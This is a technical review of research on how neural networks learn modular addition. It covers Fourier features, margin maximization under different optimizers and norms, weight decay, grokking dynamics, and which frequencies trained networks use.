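Muon, a newer optimizer, splits the averaged gradient of each weight matrix into independent directions and gives them all the same strength. Its matching norm is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* proves that Muon leads to KKT points for the margin under the largest spectral norm of any weight matrix, with assumptions similar to those for Adam. When Adam trains some of the weights, as is common, the theorem uses a hybrid of Adam's norm and Muon's. In a test on handwritten digits, the margin under each norm was largest for the optimizers that the theory links to that norm.

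The spectral norm does not favour square waves, because the Fourier transform changes it only by a constant factor. But a network can add frequencies without raising the spectral norm. One frequency occupies two directions in a matrix of input weights, its cosine and its sine, and filling the remaining directions to the same strength raises only the Euclidean norm. We therefore expect Muon to produce networks with many frequencies.

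Little follows from this about individual neurons. Rotating single-frequency hidden units into mixtures of one another leaves the spectral norm of each weight matrix unchanged, so any preference for single-frequency neurons has to come from how the mixing affects the outputs.

Theory based on training dynamics also predicts more variety. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) argues that Muon strengthens underrepresented directions in the gradient. In its analysis of neurons trained one after another, this reduces the expected number of neurons needed to learn every feature.

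Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, compared Muon and AdamW on addition mod 97, using a one-layer transformer trained on 40 percent of the pairs. The input table's spectrum had a concentration score of 0.085 with AdamW and 0.022 with Muon. The Muon score is close to 1/48, the score expected if all 48 frequencies were equally strong. The table changed by about the same relative amount with both optimizers, so the difference did not arise because Muon left the table near its random starting values. Muon's equal-strength step without its additional scaling gave a score of 0.025.

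Wang interprets this as a different solution from AdamW's sparse Fourier one, but the score averages over the whole table, as Wang acknowledges, so it can't show that individual neurons stopped being sparse. The theorem's maximum-margin network would look uniform on such a measure even though each neuron has only one frequency, because the network as a whole uses every frequency equally. The experiment also doesn't isolate the spectral norm's effect on the input table, because AdamW trained that table in every run and Muon trained only the hidden matrices.

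Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, measured margins in wide networks trained with Muon. For ReLU networks, they divided the margin by the product of the spectral norm of the output weights and the Euclidean norm of the input weights. Moderate increases in weight decay raised both this normalized margin and accuracy on unseen sums. They used the margin that 99.5 percent of training examples exceed, because a few outliers often determined the smallest margin. The maximum-margin theorems concern the smallest margin, so these results are better evidence for a link between margins and generalization than for convergence to a maximum-margin network.

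## What trained networks show about margins and single-frequency neurons

Morwani and colleagues tested their theorem by training a squared network under the conditions it assumes. The network had 500 neurons, well above the 280 the theorem requires, and they trained it on the full addition table for p = 71. They ran gradient descent for 40,000 steps with a penalty of weight 0.0001 on the L2,3 norm, and doubled the learning rate ten times, every 1,000 steps, from 0.05 to 51.2.

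The normalized margin rose during training towards the predicted maximum, which is 0.00046 for p = 71. Morwani and colleagues also measured the share of the power in each neuron's input weights at that neuron's strongest frequency. This share varied widely between neurons at the start of training and was almost exactly 1 for every neuron by the end.

The second result largely follows from the first, because a network close to the maximum margin must consist mostly of nearly pure neurons. The margin is the more informative measurement, since no theorem guarantees that gradient descent will bring it close to γ*.

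### How close the penalty lets the margin get

The theorem of Wei and colleagues about penalized training promises the maximum margin only as the penalty shrinks to zero, and the penalty in this experiment was fixed. On the full addition table, this turns out not to matter. The loss on one input pair is

log(1 + Σ e^(−q))

where q runs over the right answer's leads over the p−1 wrong answers. This function is convex, so for a given average lead, the loss is lowest when all the leads are equal. The average lead over the whole table is the average class-weighted margin, which is at most γ*ρ³ for a network with L2,3 norm ρ. The average loss is therefore at least

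log(1 + (p−1) e^(−γ*ρ³))

and only a maximum-margin network reaches this value. Whatever norm the penalty leads to, the best network of that norm has the maximum normalized margin. The experiment therefore suggests that gradient descent came close to the global minimum of the penalized loss, and not just to some KKT point.

As in their experiments on groups, Morwani and colleagues repeatedly doubled the learning rate to make up for the shrinking gradient. When steps are small, progress depends roughly on the number of steps times the learning rate. With the doublings, that product is about 1.6 million. At a constant rate of 0.05, 40,000 steps would give only 2,000, and it would take about 32 million steps to match the experiment. An ordinary run may therefore stop well short of the maximum margin. Its neurons could already be pure by then, but Morwani and colleagues show the frequency shares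 only at the start and end of training, so we can't tell when the neurons became pure.

They also trained a ReLU network with the same width and schedule but with a penalty on the Euclidean norm. Its neurons ended with about 90 percent of their power at one frequency. Since both the activation and the norm changed, this comparison can't show which change lowered the share.

### Shared input weights leave extra peaks

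He and colleagues trained 512 ReLU neurons on the full table for p = 23, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0001. Every neuron settled on one frequency, with an output phase equal to twice its input phase, and the amplitudes were nearly the same in all neurons.

They then replaced the ReLU in the trained network with other functions, without retraining. With the absolute value or the square, the network still got every answer right. With the identity or the cube, its accuracy fell to about 4 percent, which is chance level for 23 answers. This happens because ReLU(z) equals (z + |z|)/2, and when the phases are spread evenly, the contributions of z cancel across neurons while those of |z| remain. The square behaves enough like |z| to take its place. This supports using squared neurons to explain how a trained ReLU network adds, even if the exact shapes of the weights differ.

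However, unlike the theorem's network, this one uses the same input vector for both numbers, which is why it also raises the outputs for 2a and 2b. To see where these extra peaks come from, write A, B and C again for the angles 2πζa/p, 2πζb/p and 2πζc/p. For a squared neuron with input phase φ,

(cos(A+φ) + cos(B+φ))² = (1 + cos(A−B)) (1 + cos(A+B+2φ))

Multiplying by the output weight cos(C+2φ) and averaging over evenly spread phases gives

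½ (1 + cos(A−B)) cos(A+B−C) = ½ cos(A+B−C) + ¼ cos(2A−C) + ¼ cos(2B−C)

The last two terms are the extra peaks. They come from the factor 1 + cos(A−B), which contains no phase and so does not average out across neurons. With separate input vectors, this factor becomes 1 + cos(A−B+θᵤ−θᵥ), and neurons with different values of θᵤ − θᵥ can cancel the unwanted cosine. A shared input vector forces θᵤ = θᵥ, so no choice of phases can cancel the cosine.

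The extra peaks also make the margin uneven. When a = b, all three peaks fall on the right answer. If every frequency has an equal share, the margin on these pairs is four times as large as on other pairs. A maximum-margin network in the theorem's sense has the same margin on every pair. He and colleagues' network therefore supports the prediction about single neurons but can't confirm the one about how neurons combine.

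### Cosines and square waves

Some networks trained with AdamW learn a different waveform. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* reports on networks of 256 ReLU neurons for p = 97, trained on 30 percent of the pairs with a weight decay of 1.0. In most neurons, the input weights were close to square waves, with intermediate values only near sign changes. The output phase still matched the sum of the input phases almost perfectly, and in every neuron with a clear period, all three weight vectors had the same strongest frequency.

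AdamW's cap on each weight favours square waves, but these weights had a typical amplitude of about 0.45, below the cap of 1.

The paper suggests another reason, that square waves suit ReLU better. It compares hand-built networks with random phases, using cosines or square waves as input weights and cosines as output weights. Their average accuracies for p = 97 were:

| Neurons | ReLU, cosine inputs | ReLU, square-wave inputs | Squared, cosine inputs | Squared, square-wave inputs |
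|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 36.5% | 44.5% | 95.6% | 80.2% |
| 128 | 74.8% | 79.7% | 99.97% | 98.6% |
| 256 | 97.9% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |

Square waves improve accuracy with ReLU but reduce it with the square activation. The two explanations therefore lead to different predictions for squared neurons trained with AdamW, which should learn square waves if the cap determines their shape and cosines if accuracy does.

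Plain gradient training also distorts ReLU neurons' cosines by adding waves at multiples of their frequency. In He and colleagues' experiment, these waves appeared at three and five times the original frequency in the input weights, and at two and three times in the output weights. Their Proposition 6.3 states the reverse, with only odd multiples in the output weights. A direct calculation of the early gradient agrees with the experiment and shows that the wave at three times the frequency flattens the cosine's peaks, as in a square wave. This would help explain why Morwani and colleagues' ReLU neurons reached only about 90 percent of their power at a single frequency, since a pure cosine has 100 percent and a square wave has about 81 percent.

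### When the sparsity appears

Both explanations predict single-frequency neurons, so when these neurons form is more informative than whether they exist at the end of training. If the starting weights determine the features, each neuron should have a dominant frequency before the network has fitted its training data. If margin maximization produces the features, neurons could continue to mix frequencies until after that point, and weight decay should speed up the shift to a single frequency.

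These stages are easier to separate when part of the table is held out, because accuracy on unseen pairs then shows when the network stops relying on memorized answers. He et al. trained on 75 percent of the pairs for p = 23, with a weight decay of 2.0, and describe three stages.

In the first stage, the network memorizes its training pairs. It starts with the pairs (a, b) whose mirror image (b, a) is also in the training data, and its accuracy on the other training pairs falls to zero before it learns them too. By the end of this stage, around step 2,200, it answers about 70 percent of held-out pairs correctly. All of these correct answers are on pairs whose mirror image was in the training data, which make up about 72 percent of the held-out pairs. Because the network's input weights are shared, it gives the same answer for (a, b) and (b, a). It gets every pair that is new in both orders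 wrong. But a leading frequency is already visible in its neurons, along with smaller amounts of other frequencies.

In the second stage, the leading frequency keeps growing while the others shrink, and the loss on held-out pairs drops sharply. From about step 10,000, the training loss is so small that weight decay dominates. The weights get smaller, and accuracy slowly approaches 100 percent.

In this run, each explanation accounts for a different part of the process. The leading frequency emerges during memorization, as the explanation based on starting weights predicts. The cleanup comes later, when the network already fits its training data. He and colleagues base their claim that weight decay causes the cleanup on changes in the weight norm. They do not compare runs with different amounts of decay.

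### A late switch after large starting weights

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, varied the weight decay. They trained a network of 1,024 ReLU neurons on 40 percent of the pairs for p = 97, using gradient descent on all the training pairs at once. With a weight decay of 0.0001, the network fitted its training pairs within a million steps, while its accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed close to chance. Over the next several million steps, that accuracy jumped to 100 percent. Stronger decay made the jump happen earlier, until the decay was so strong that the network couldn't fit the training pairs at all. Larger starting weights delayed the jump.

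Without weight decay, the network still reached perfect accuracy, but gradually. But Ding and colleagues' network with a shared table of input vectors failed to generalize without decay. The need for decay may therefore depend on the architecture or on how long training continues.

Lyu and colleagues explain the sudden jump with a theorem about large starting weights. Suppose we multiply a fixed set of starting weights by a large factor α and arrange for the initial outputs to be zero. In a network of degree 3, changing the direction of the weights by a tiny amount δ changes the outputs by roughly α³δ. With α = 100, changing the direction by one part in a million moves the outputs by about 1. The network can therefore fit its training data while its weights barely change direction. It behaves like a linear model built on fixed random features, and a neuron that starts as a mixture of frequencies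 remains a mixture.

Meanwhile, weight decay of strength λ shrinks the weights in proportion to e^(−λt). By time log(α)/λ, they have shrunk by a factor of α, and tiny changes of direction are no longer enough. Lyu and colleagues prove that shortly afterwards, the direction of the weights approaches that of a KKT point of the margin problem. The timing fits their experiment reasonably well. With a learning rate of 0.002, a decay of 0.0001 shrinks the weights by a factor of e about every 5 million steps.

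The theorem applies to smooth homogeneous networks with two possible answers, so it doesn't directly cover ReLU networks with 97 possible answers. It also guarantees only a KKT point, and on the addition table some KKT points have no sparse neurons. The theorem therefore supports the idea that weight decay drives a late change of features, but it doesn't show that the new features must be sinusoids.

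Sparsity can thus appear early or late, depending on the size of the starting weights. When they are small, a frequency can become dominant before the network fits any of the data, but when they are large, this doesn't happen until weight decay has shrunk them. The random start may still matter in that case, because the direction of the weights hardly changes during memorization. A frequency that began with an advantage in some neuron still has it when the features start to change. No one seems to have checked whether these early advantages predict the final frequencies in networks with large starting weights.

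### Structure hidden by memorized answers

If single-frequency structure forms before a network generalizes, it should be possible to extract it at that stage. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* describes a method that keeps only each neuron's strongest frequency and three phases, and rebuilds the weights from them as ideal waves. When the network first got 99 percent of its training pairs right, it still got almost all held-out pairs wrong, but the weights rebuilt at that point reached substantial accuracy on the held-out pairs.

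The effect was even larger when 30 percent of the training labels were random errors. The final network got only 0.4 percent of held-out pairs right, while the version rebuilt with square-wave inputs got 95.8 percent right. A control with random weights showed that rebuilding alone did not produce this accuracy.

Liu and Lu found the same pattern when up to 80 percent of the labels were wrong. They trained ReLU networks on half the pairs for p = 113 and split each neuron into two parts, its strongest frequency and everything else. The strongest frequencies alone gave nearly perfect accuracy on unseen pairs, while the remainder mostly reproduced the wrong labels.

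These networks need the extra frequencies to fit their data. We can show this for squared neurons by counting. However many single-frequency neurons a network has at a given frequency, their outputs are combinations of only 18 basic patterns. For p = 113, all 56 frequencies together provide 1,008 patterns, far too few to fit arbitrary labels on more than 6,000 training pairs. A squared network that memorizes many random labels must therefore contain mixed neurons, even if it has the largest possible margin on those labels. Margin maximization favours sparse neurons for modular addition because of the structure of the addition table, and it can favour mixed ones when the training data lack that structure.

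The experiments show that a network's accuracy doesn't reliably indicate when its features formed, because memorized answers can hide a working set of sinusoids. Neither experiment shows what selected the strongest frequencies.

The training loss is a poor guide too. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained 512 ReLU neurons for p = 31, starting from a large first layer. They updated the hidden weights with a variant of Muon in which every step has the same length before weight decay, however small the gradient. In each of 20 runs, they examined steps 4,500 to 12,000, a window they had chosen in advance. The network classified every training pair correctly throughout, and the training loss varied by less than 8 percent, while accuracy on held-out pairs rose from zero to more than 90 percent.

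To follow the features, they measured how much of the variation in the hidden neurons' outputs depends only on a + b. This fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12, which is about what we would expect from pure ReLU neurons. For a ReLU neuron with pure cosine inputs of equal amplitude, the output has a variance of 0.336 and the part that depends only on a + b has a variance of 0.038, which gives a fraction of 0.11. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan note that the fraction would be 0.4 in the theorem's maximum-margin network, but that network uses squared neurons, so the lower value doesn't show that the trained neurons were far from pure sinusoids. The measure also can't confirm that each neuron has only one frequency, and square-wave inputs give nearly the same value as pure cosines.

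Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also fitted new output weights to the hidden neurons, using only the training pairs. The refitted network reached 90 percent accuracy on held-out pairs more than 3,000 steps before the original. The hidden neurons had therefore become useful before the network's own output weights were well fitted to them.

These results affect how we should interpret He and colleagues' experiments on groups, where features formed while the loss stayed near the value for guessing. The loss can also stay flat while a network learns features long after it has fitted its training data. To distinguish between the two explanations, we need to measure each neuron's frequency content throughout training, starting from the initial weights, in runs that differ only in the scale of those weights and in weight decay.

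### A neuron that does not become sparse

One open problem was whether a single ReLU neuron, trained on the full table without weight decay, almost surely ends up with a single frequency if it responds to at least one input pair at the start. Memana answered this with a counterexample published in August 2026.

The construction works for every prime p of at least 5. Here is an example with p = 5:

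- The input vectors u and v are both (0.5, −1, −1, −1, −1).
- The output vector w is (−1, 0, 0, 0, 0).

The neuron responds only to the pair (0, 0), where its input weights sum to 1. On every other pair the sum is negative, so ReLU outputs zero. The right answer for (0, 0) is 0, but w is lowest at position 0, so the neuron's response makes the right answer less likely.

Training can reduce the loss in two ways, by raising w at position 0 or by weakening the neuron's response, and gradient descent does both at once. Let s be the response u(0) + v(0), and let g be the gap between the other output weights and w(0). Memana shows that

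g² − p s² / (2(p−1))

stays constant during training. In this example, it equals 1 − 0.625 = 0.375. When the response s reaches zero, the gap g is therefore still √0.375 = 0.61. The right answer still has the lowest output weight, so the response keeps falling until it reaches zero, which takes a finite time. From then on, the neuron responds to nothing. Its gradient is zero, and its weights never change again.

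At that point, u and v are both (0, −1, −1, −1, −1), and w has one entry that is 0.61 lower than the rest. Each vector is a constant plus a multiple of a one-hot vector, so it has equal power at every nonzero frequency.

The neuron still fails after small changes to its starting weights, so this kind of failure has a positive probability when the weights start as independent normal random numbers. But the probability is tiny for larger moduli. For exactly one pair to be active, the 2p numbers u(a) and −v(b) must fall into one particular arrangement when sorted by size. The chance of this is 1 in 252 for p = 5 and about 1 in 8 trillion for p = 23, before we consider the output weights. Starts with more active pairs might also fail, but we can't tell from this construction how often.

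An appendix drafted by OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol proves stronger versions. In one, the neuron never dies and instead memorizes a single entry of the table. Its weights grow without limit, and their direction again approaches an equal spread over all frequencies. Another covers ordinary gradient descent with a fixed step size, where a single step can permanently switch the neuron off.

The counterexample refutes the general claim that training aligns every initially active ReLU neuron to one frequency. It also limits how far we can extend the theory of small starting weights from squared neurons to ReLU. The construction constrains only the relative sizes of the weights, so shrinking all the weights by the same factor doesn't prevent the failure. It occurs because ReLU is exactly zero over a range of inputs. A squared neuron has no such range, so the results for squared neurons stand. The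 question remains open for softplus, a smooth version of ReLU that is always positive.

Lyu and Li's results on margins in homogeneous networks don't apply to this neuron either, because they require the network to fit its data. In a wide network that does fit the table, a dead neuron contributes nothing to the outputs. Weight decay would shrink its weights towards zero without changing their proportions, so the neuron would keep its mix of frequencies but account for less and less of the network's norm. Trained networks do contain some neurons without a clear frequency, whatever their origin. In the 256-neuron networks that learned square waves, these neurons had small output weights, and removing all of them changed the accuracy by only 0.0004 on average.

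## How many frequencies trained networks use, and which ones

The number of frequencies a trained network uses depends strongly on its architecture. One-layer networks with many neurons tend to use all of them. Morwani and colleagues found all 35 in their network with squared activations for p = 71, and He and colleagues found all 11 in their ReLU network for p = 23. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used five of the 56 possible frequencies.

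| Network | Modulus | Frequencies available | Hidden neurons | Frequencies used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, squared, Morwani and colleagues | 71 | 35 | 500 | 35 |
| One layer, ReLU, He and colleagues | 23 | 11 | 512 | 11 |
| One layer, squared, He and colleagues | 15 | 7 | 1,024 | 7, nearly evenly |
| Shared input table, two ReLU layers, Ding and colleagues | 59 | 29 | 200 | 3 to 5 |
| Transformer, Nanda and colleagues | 113 | 56 | 512 | 5 (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) |

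The counts may be small because the networks have too few neurons, the inputs share a table, weight decay removes neurons, training stops too early, or a few frequencies are enough.

### Too few neurons

Suppose each neuron picks one of F frequencies at random, independently of the others. With m neurons, the expected number of missing frequencies is

F (1 − 1/F)^m

To bring this down to 0.05, a network needs 57 neurons for p = 23, 226 for p = 71 and 390 for p = 113. All the one-layer networks in the table are well above these widths, so random choices alone would explain why they use every frequency.

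The transformer is also wide enough that its neurons would almost certainly cover all 56 frequencies if each neuron's frequency were independent and uniformly random. With 512 neurons, the expected number of missing frequencies would be 0.006. But over 400 of the neurons each closely followed one of the same five frequencies. There is practically no chance of this happening independently, so something must have linked the neurons' frequencies.

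In He and colleagues' hand-set networks of 128 neurons, loss was lowest when the networks used all the frequencies. This is evidence against the idea that a network with a limited number of neurons does better by concentrating them on a few frequencies.

### A shared input table

Ding and colleagues' network and the transformer both first look up each input number in a trainable table that all their neurons share. In the one-layer networks, each neuron has its own weight for every input number.

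The transformer's table has 128 directions, enough for every frequency. Each frequency takes up two directions, one for its cosine and one for its sine, so all 56 need 112.

But with a shared table, weight decay penalizes additional frequencies. Let U be the matrix whose columns are the neurons' input vectors. In a one-layer network, weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared entries of U, which doesn't depend on how many frequencies the neurons use. With a shared table E, U is the product EA, where A contains the neurons' own weights, and weight decay penalizes ‖E‖² + ‖A‖². The smallest possible value of this penalty for a given U is twice the sum of U's singular values, which measure the strength of U in each of its independent directions.

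The sum of U's singular values grows when the same total strength is spread over more directions. If neurons of equal length have evenly spread phases and are divided equally among F frequencies, U has 2F directions of equal strength. Each singular value is then proportional to 1/√F, so their sum is proportional to √F. Going from five frequencies to 56 multiplies the sum by √(56/5), or about 3.3.

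If the transformer's five frequencies all had the same strength, the right answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answer 0.52, a lead of 0.48. With all 56 frequencies, the lead would be 1.01, about 2.1 times as large. In a simplified network with a shared table, one layer of ReLU neurons and output weights, the squared norm needed for a fixed margin is proportional to (cost / lead)^(2/3). Going from five frequencies to 56 multiplies the cost by more than it multiplies the lead, so the network with five frequencies reaches the same margin with smaller weights.

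This calculation is rough, and the transformer has more parts than the simplified network. But it suggests that the transformer's small number of frequencies isn't evidence against margin maximization itself. The maximum-margin network can change with the architecture and norm, and with a shared table it may use few frequencies.

The calculation also fits two earlier results. Ding and colleagues' network kept all its frequencies without weight decay, and fewer as the decay increased. Training the hidden matrices of Wang's transformer with Muon, whose matching norm doesn't penalize extra directions, made the frequencies in the input table nearly equal in strength. That experiment also shows that a transformer with a shared table doesn't have to use few frequencies.

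### Neurons that weight decay removes

Weight decay can also reduce the number of active neurons. Wang and colleagues trained 2,000 neurons with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, on 80 percent of the pairs for p = 113. They had replaced a tenth of the training labels with random ones. Most neurons shrank towards zero, but a few grew, and these had most of their strength at one frequency.

Their equations for small weights explain why. Take one frequency in one neuron, with aligned phases and the same amplitude x in all three weight vectors. Its growth follows

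dx/dt = Cx² − λx

where λ is the strength of the weight decay and C is a constant. The growth term contains x² and the decay term contains x, so the frequency grows only if x starts above λ/C. If none of a neuron's frequencies starts high enough, the whole neuron dies out.

Without decay, these networks memorized their training data, including the random labels, and got the held-out pairs wrong. With a decay strength of λ = 0.0001, they fitted nearly all the training data and also got nearly all the held-out pairs right. With λ = 0.0005, they still generalized but no longer reproduced the random labels. With λ = 0.001, they failed to learn.

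Losing neurons is unlikely to leave only a handful of frequencies, though. If 90 percent of 2,000 neurons died at random, the 200 survivors would miss only about 1.5 of the 56 frequencies on average. To leave only five frequencies, all but five or six neurons would have to die. The transformer had hundreds of active neurons, so neuron loss can't explain its five frequencies.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* separates the number of neurons a network uses from the computation they perform. Its networks have two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons and learn addition modulo 31 from 60 percent of the pairs. Its main measure, the effective neuron count, is calculated from the sizes of each neuron's outgoing weights. The count is 256 if all neurons in a layer have equally large outgoing weights and 1 if only one neuron has nonzero outgoing weights.

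With Adam and a weight decay that Adam rescales along with the gradient, the first layer had an effective count of about 154. Around 84 neurons had outgoing weights below a tenth of the average. When the paper changed the learning rule to make the gradients of all the neurons' input weights the same size, without changing their directions, the effective count rose to 254 and average accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 99.8 to 97.6 percent.

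The networks used the same Fourier method under both rules. According to the paper, neurons go unused when their gradients are too small compared with the part of the update that doesn't depend on the gradient, such as weight decay. This condition is much like the one in Wang and colleagues' equation. When the learning rule equalizes the gradients, no neuron learns much more slowly than the others.

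The effective count measures how many neurons contribute to the computation. A network could raise it without using more frequencies, by spreading the same few over 254 neurons instead of 154. Even 154 neurons is about ten times the 15 frequencies available for p = 31, so a shortage of neurons can't explain why these networks use only a few frequencies.

These networks also have no shared input table, so a table isn't the only possible cause of a small set of frequencies. A second hidden layer may have a similar effect, because all of its neurons take their input from the same first layer. Nobody seems to have compared one and two hidden layers with everything else equal.

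### Stopping early, and having enough

If a network learns frequencies one at a time, stopping training early could leave some out. Networks learn this way in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, where the inputs contain some frequencies more strongly than others. If training stopped on the first plateau, the network would have only one frequency.

Training longer has the opposite effect in networks with a shared table. Ding and colleagues' table starts with every frequency and loses most of them during training, so stopping earlier would leave more. In one-layer networks with one-hot inputs, the frequencies grow side by side from the start, and the main effect of stopping early would be to leave the neurons impure.

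*Grokking Can Be Steered* reports some data on when the number of neurons in use changes, but none for frequencies. When its networks first fitted their training data, their neurons had almost equal outgoing weights. The effective number of neurons then fell during the delay before generalization. After accuracy on held-out pairs reached 95 percent, that number changed by at most 5 percent of the layer's width, so the unused neurons don't result from stopping training too soon.

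A few frequencies can also be enough for a substantial fraction of the maximum margin. The transformer's five frequencies have a lead of 0.48 out of a possible 1.01, so they would give a squared network with balanced phases nearly half the maximum margin. The number of frequencies needed for a given fraction of the maximum grows only with log p, according to McCracken and colleagues' bound.

This helps explain why a network with few frequencies gains little from adding more. Once all the answers are right, the loss is already small, and scaling up the weights reduces it further. But this doesn't explain why the other frequencies disappear. A one-layer network for p = 71 keeps all 35, even though far fewer would be enough. The weight decay penalty on the shared table provides a reason for removing them.

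### Why no single frequency has an advantage

Nothing about frequency 14 makes it better suited to addition mod 113 than frequency 1. We can see this by relabelling the numbers. Choose a nonzero k and replace every a, b and c by ka, kb and kc mod p. Because p is prime, each number gets a different new label. The sums remain correct, since

ka + kb = k(a + b)

The full table therefore contains exactly the same examples as before, in a different order.

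Now apply the same relabelling to a network by moving entry ka of each weight vector to position a. A cosine of frequency ζ becomes

cos(2πζ(ka)/p) = cos(2π(kζ)a/p)

which is a cosine of frequency kζ, or of its mirror image p − kζ after reducing mod p. For p = 7 and k = 3, frequency 1 becomes frequency 3, frequency 3 becomes frequency 2 and frequency 2 becomes frequency 1. A suitable k can turn any frequency into any other.

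The relabelled network has the same weights in a different order, so its L2,3 norm, Euclidean norm, largest weight and spectral norms are unchanged. It also has the same set of margins over the addition table. Therefore, no criterion based on the margin and one of these norms favors one frequency over another.

The argument also applies to training. If we reorder the starting weights, gradient descent on the full table produces the same run with its weights reordered, as do Adam and Muon. When the starting weights are drawn independently from one distribution, every reordering is equally likely. So if a neuron ends up with a single frequency, each of the (p−1)/2 possibilities is equally likely.

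This agrees with a theorem by He and colleagues for squared neurons and commutative groups. They also prove that the winning frequency's phase is uniformly random and independent of which frequency wins.

Both explanations of the sinusoids therefore predict that no frequency will be favoured over many runs. To tell them apart, we have to check in individual runs whether the starting weights predict the outcome or later training evens out the frequencies' shares.

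### Some combinations are better than others

The symmetry makes all single frequencies equivalent, but not all sets of frequencies. Relabelling preserves a set's size, and even some sets of the same size can't be turned into each other. For p = 113, there are about 3.8 million sets of five frequencies. They fall into 68,211 families of 56 equivalent sets each, and the margin can differ between families.

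He and colleagues' hand-set networks show how much this matters. For each number of frequencies, they averaged the loss over every possible choice:

| Frequencies | Average loss | Standard deviation across choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.088 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

With one frequency, the loss varies by about 1 percent. Exact symmetry would make the loss identical if every network used the same phases, so this variation probably comes from differences in the phases. The standard deviation of the loss is more than half the average with four frequencies and over three times the average with eight. With eight, a few poor combinations must therefore account for much of the loss.

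A preference for large margins could therefore show up in which frequencies trained networks combine. The transformer's five frequencies are a fairly good combination. By a rough estimate, a random set of five for p = 113 would typically leave some wrong answer with a score of about 0.7, compared with 0.52 for the transformer's set. One network is very little evidence, and its frequencies weren't exactly equal in strength. But if we made the same comparison over hundreds of runs and the surviving sets were consistently better than random ones, independent races inside each neuron could not be the whole explanation.

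The interactions that Ding and colleagues found between pairs of frequencies in a shared table give some reason to expect this.

### What breaks the tie

When a network trains on the full addition table with one-hot inputs and a prime modulus, only the random starting weights and any randomness in the training procedure can break the symmetry between frequencies in a particular run.

Leaving out part of the table also breaks the symmetry, because multiplying by k maps the training pairs to a different set. Some frequencies then fit the training pairs slightly better than others. For example, a squared neuron made of three cosines with amplitude 1 and phase zero has a class-weighted margin that averages 0.5 over the full table, with a standard deviation of about 1.03 across pairs. Training on a random 30 percent of the pairs for p = 113 typically shifts that average by an estimated 0.014,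 or about 3 percent.

By comparison, the standard deviation of a frequency's starting amplitude is about half its mean. In a one-layer network with a large modulus, the starting weights should therefore matter much more than the choice of training pairs, except when the leading frequencies are nearly tied. Wang and colleagues prove that the error from using only part of the table averages to zero over random choices of training pairs, and they bound its variance by a quantity that shrinks as p grows. Randomly chosen training pairs therefore favour no frequency on average, though a particular selection may favour some.

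An uneven input encoding breaks the tie between frequencies more strongly, and in every run. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, the network learned the frequencies in order from strongest to weakest in the encoding. Relabelling the numbers would change such an encoding, so the symmetry argument no longer applies.

When the modulus is composite, multiplying by k is a valid relabelling only if k shares no factor with the modulus. For modulus 15, multiplying by 3 isn't valid because it sends both 0 and 5 to 0. The valid values of k connect frequencies 1, 2, 4 and 7 with one another and frequency 3 with frequency 6, but leave frequency 5 on its own. A cosine of frequency 5 repeats every three numbers, so it gives the answers 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13 the same score. A network with only that frequency therefore can't solve the task, although a network with only frequency 1 can.

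Even so, He and colleagues found that their 1,024 neurons were spread nearly evenly over the seven frequencies for modulus 15. Their theorem predicts this because the approximate equations for the first stage of training have more symmetry than the table. While the outputs are close to zero, each frequency contributes a product of its three Fourier coefficients, in the same form for every frequency. Frequency 5 therefore plays the same role in these equations as the others, even though it repeats too often to identify an answer. Later training could separate it from the others, but the experiment measured the frequencies after a stage in which only the directions of the weights changed and the outputs stayed small.

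The maximum margin doesn't favour particular frequencies for modulus 15 either, provided the network can use all of them. The calculations used for a prime modulus still work here, and they give every frequency the same best score for a neuron and an equal share of the total cubed length. The differences between frequencies would matter only in a network that used some of them but not all.

### Predicting a neuron's frequency from its starting weights

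If the starting weights determine which frequency comes to dominate a neuron, we should be able to predict that frequency before training. Wang and colleagues' method is to solve the equations for small weights separately for each frequency in the neuron and find the time at which its amplitude would become infinite without weight decay. The frequency with the shortest time should dominate. Real amplitudes don't become infinite, because the equations stop applying once the weights are large, but the calculation identifies the frequency whose amplitude becomes large first.

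When the phases are aligned and the amplitudes all equal x, the equation without decay is dx/dt = Cx². Its solution becomes infinite at time 1/(Cx₀), where x₀ is the starting amplitude, so doubling x₀ halves the time. A misaligned frequency takes longer because its phases have to align first.

Weight decay doesn't change the order. To see why, write each amplitude as x = e^(−λt) y. The equation dx/dt = Cx² − λx then becomes

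dy/ds = Cy², where s = (1 − e^(−λt))/λ

This is the equation without decay, but in a rescaled time s that advances more and more slowly and never reaches 1/λ. The rescaling is the same for all frequencies, so they finish in the same order as before. If even the fastest one needs more than 1/λ of rescaled time, none of them finishes and the neuron dies out. In this approximation, weight decay determines whether a neuron survives but not which frequency it learns.

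Wang and colleagues tested the simplified equations against real training. They ran both on 50 GELU neurons with the full addition table for p = 7, using the same starting weights and a weight decay of 0.0001. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and for 93 percent of those, the simplified equations gave the same frequency as real training.

The agreement is well above the one third we would expect from guessing among the three frequencies for p = 7. In the simplified equations, the neurons don't affect one another, so the agreement suggests that starting weights determined which frequency most neurons learned, with little influence from what the other neurons had learned.

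However, the result comes from a small and favourable case. The figure covers only the 25 or so neurons that had a dominant frequency, so a difference of two neurons would change it by 8 percentage points. It excludes the other half of the neurons, which had no clear winner. Each frequency also competed with only two others. With p = 113 it would compete with 55, and the two strongest would usually start closer together, so small errors in the equations could change the winner more often.

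Choosing the frequency with the largest starting amplitude might already predict most winners, but Wang and colleagues do not report how well this simpler rule does. It would help to repeat the test on a larger modulus, with several sets of starting weights and this rule as a baseline.

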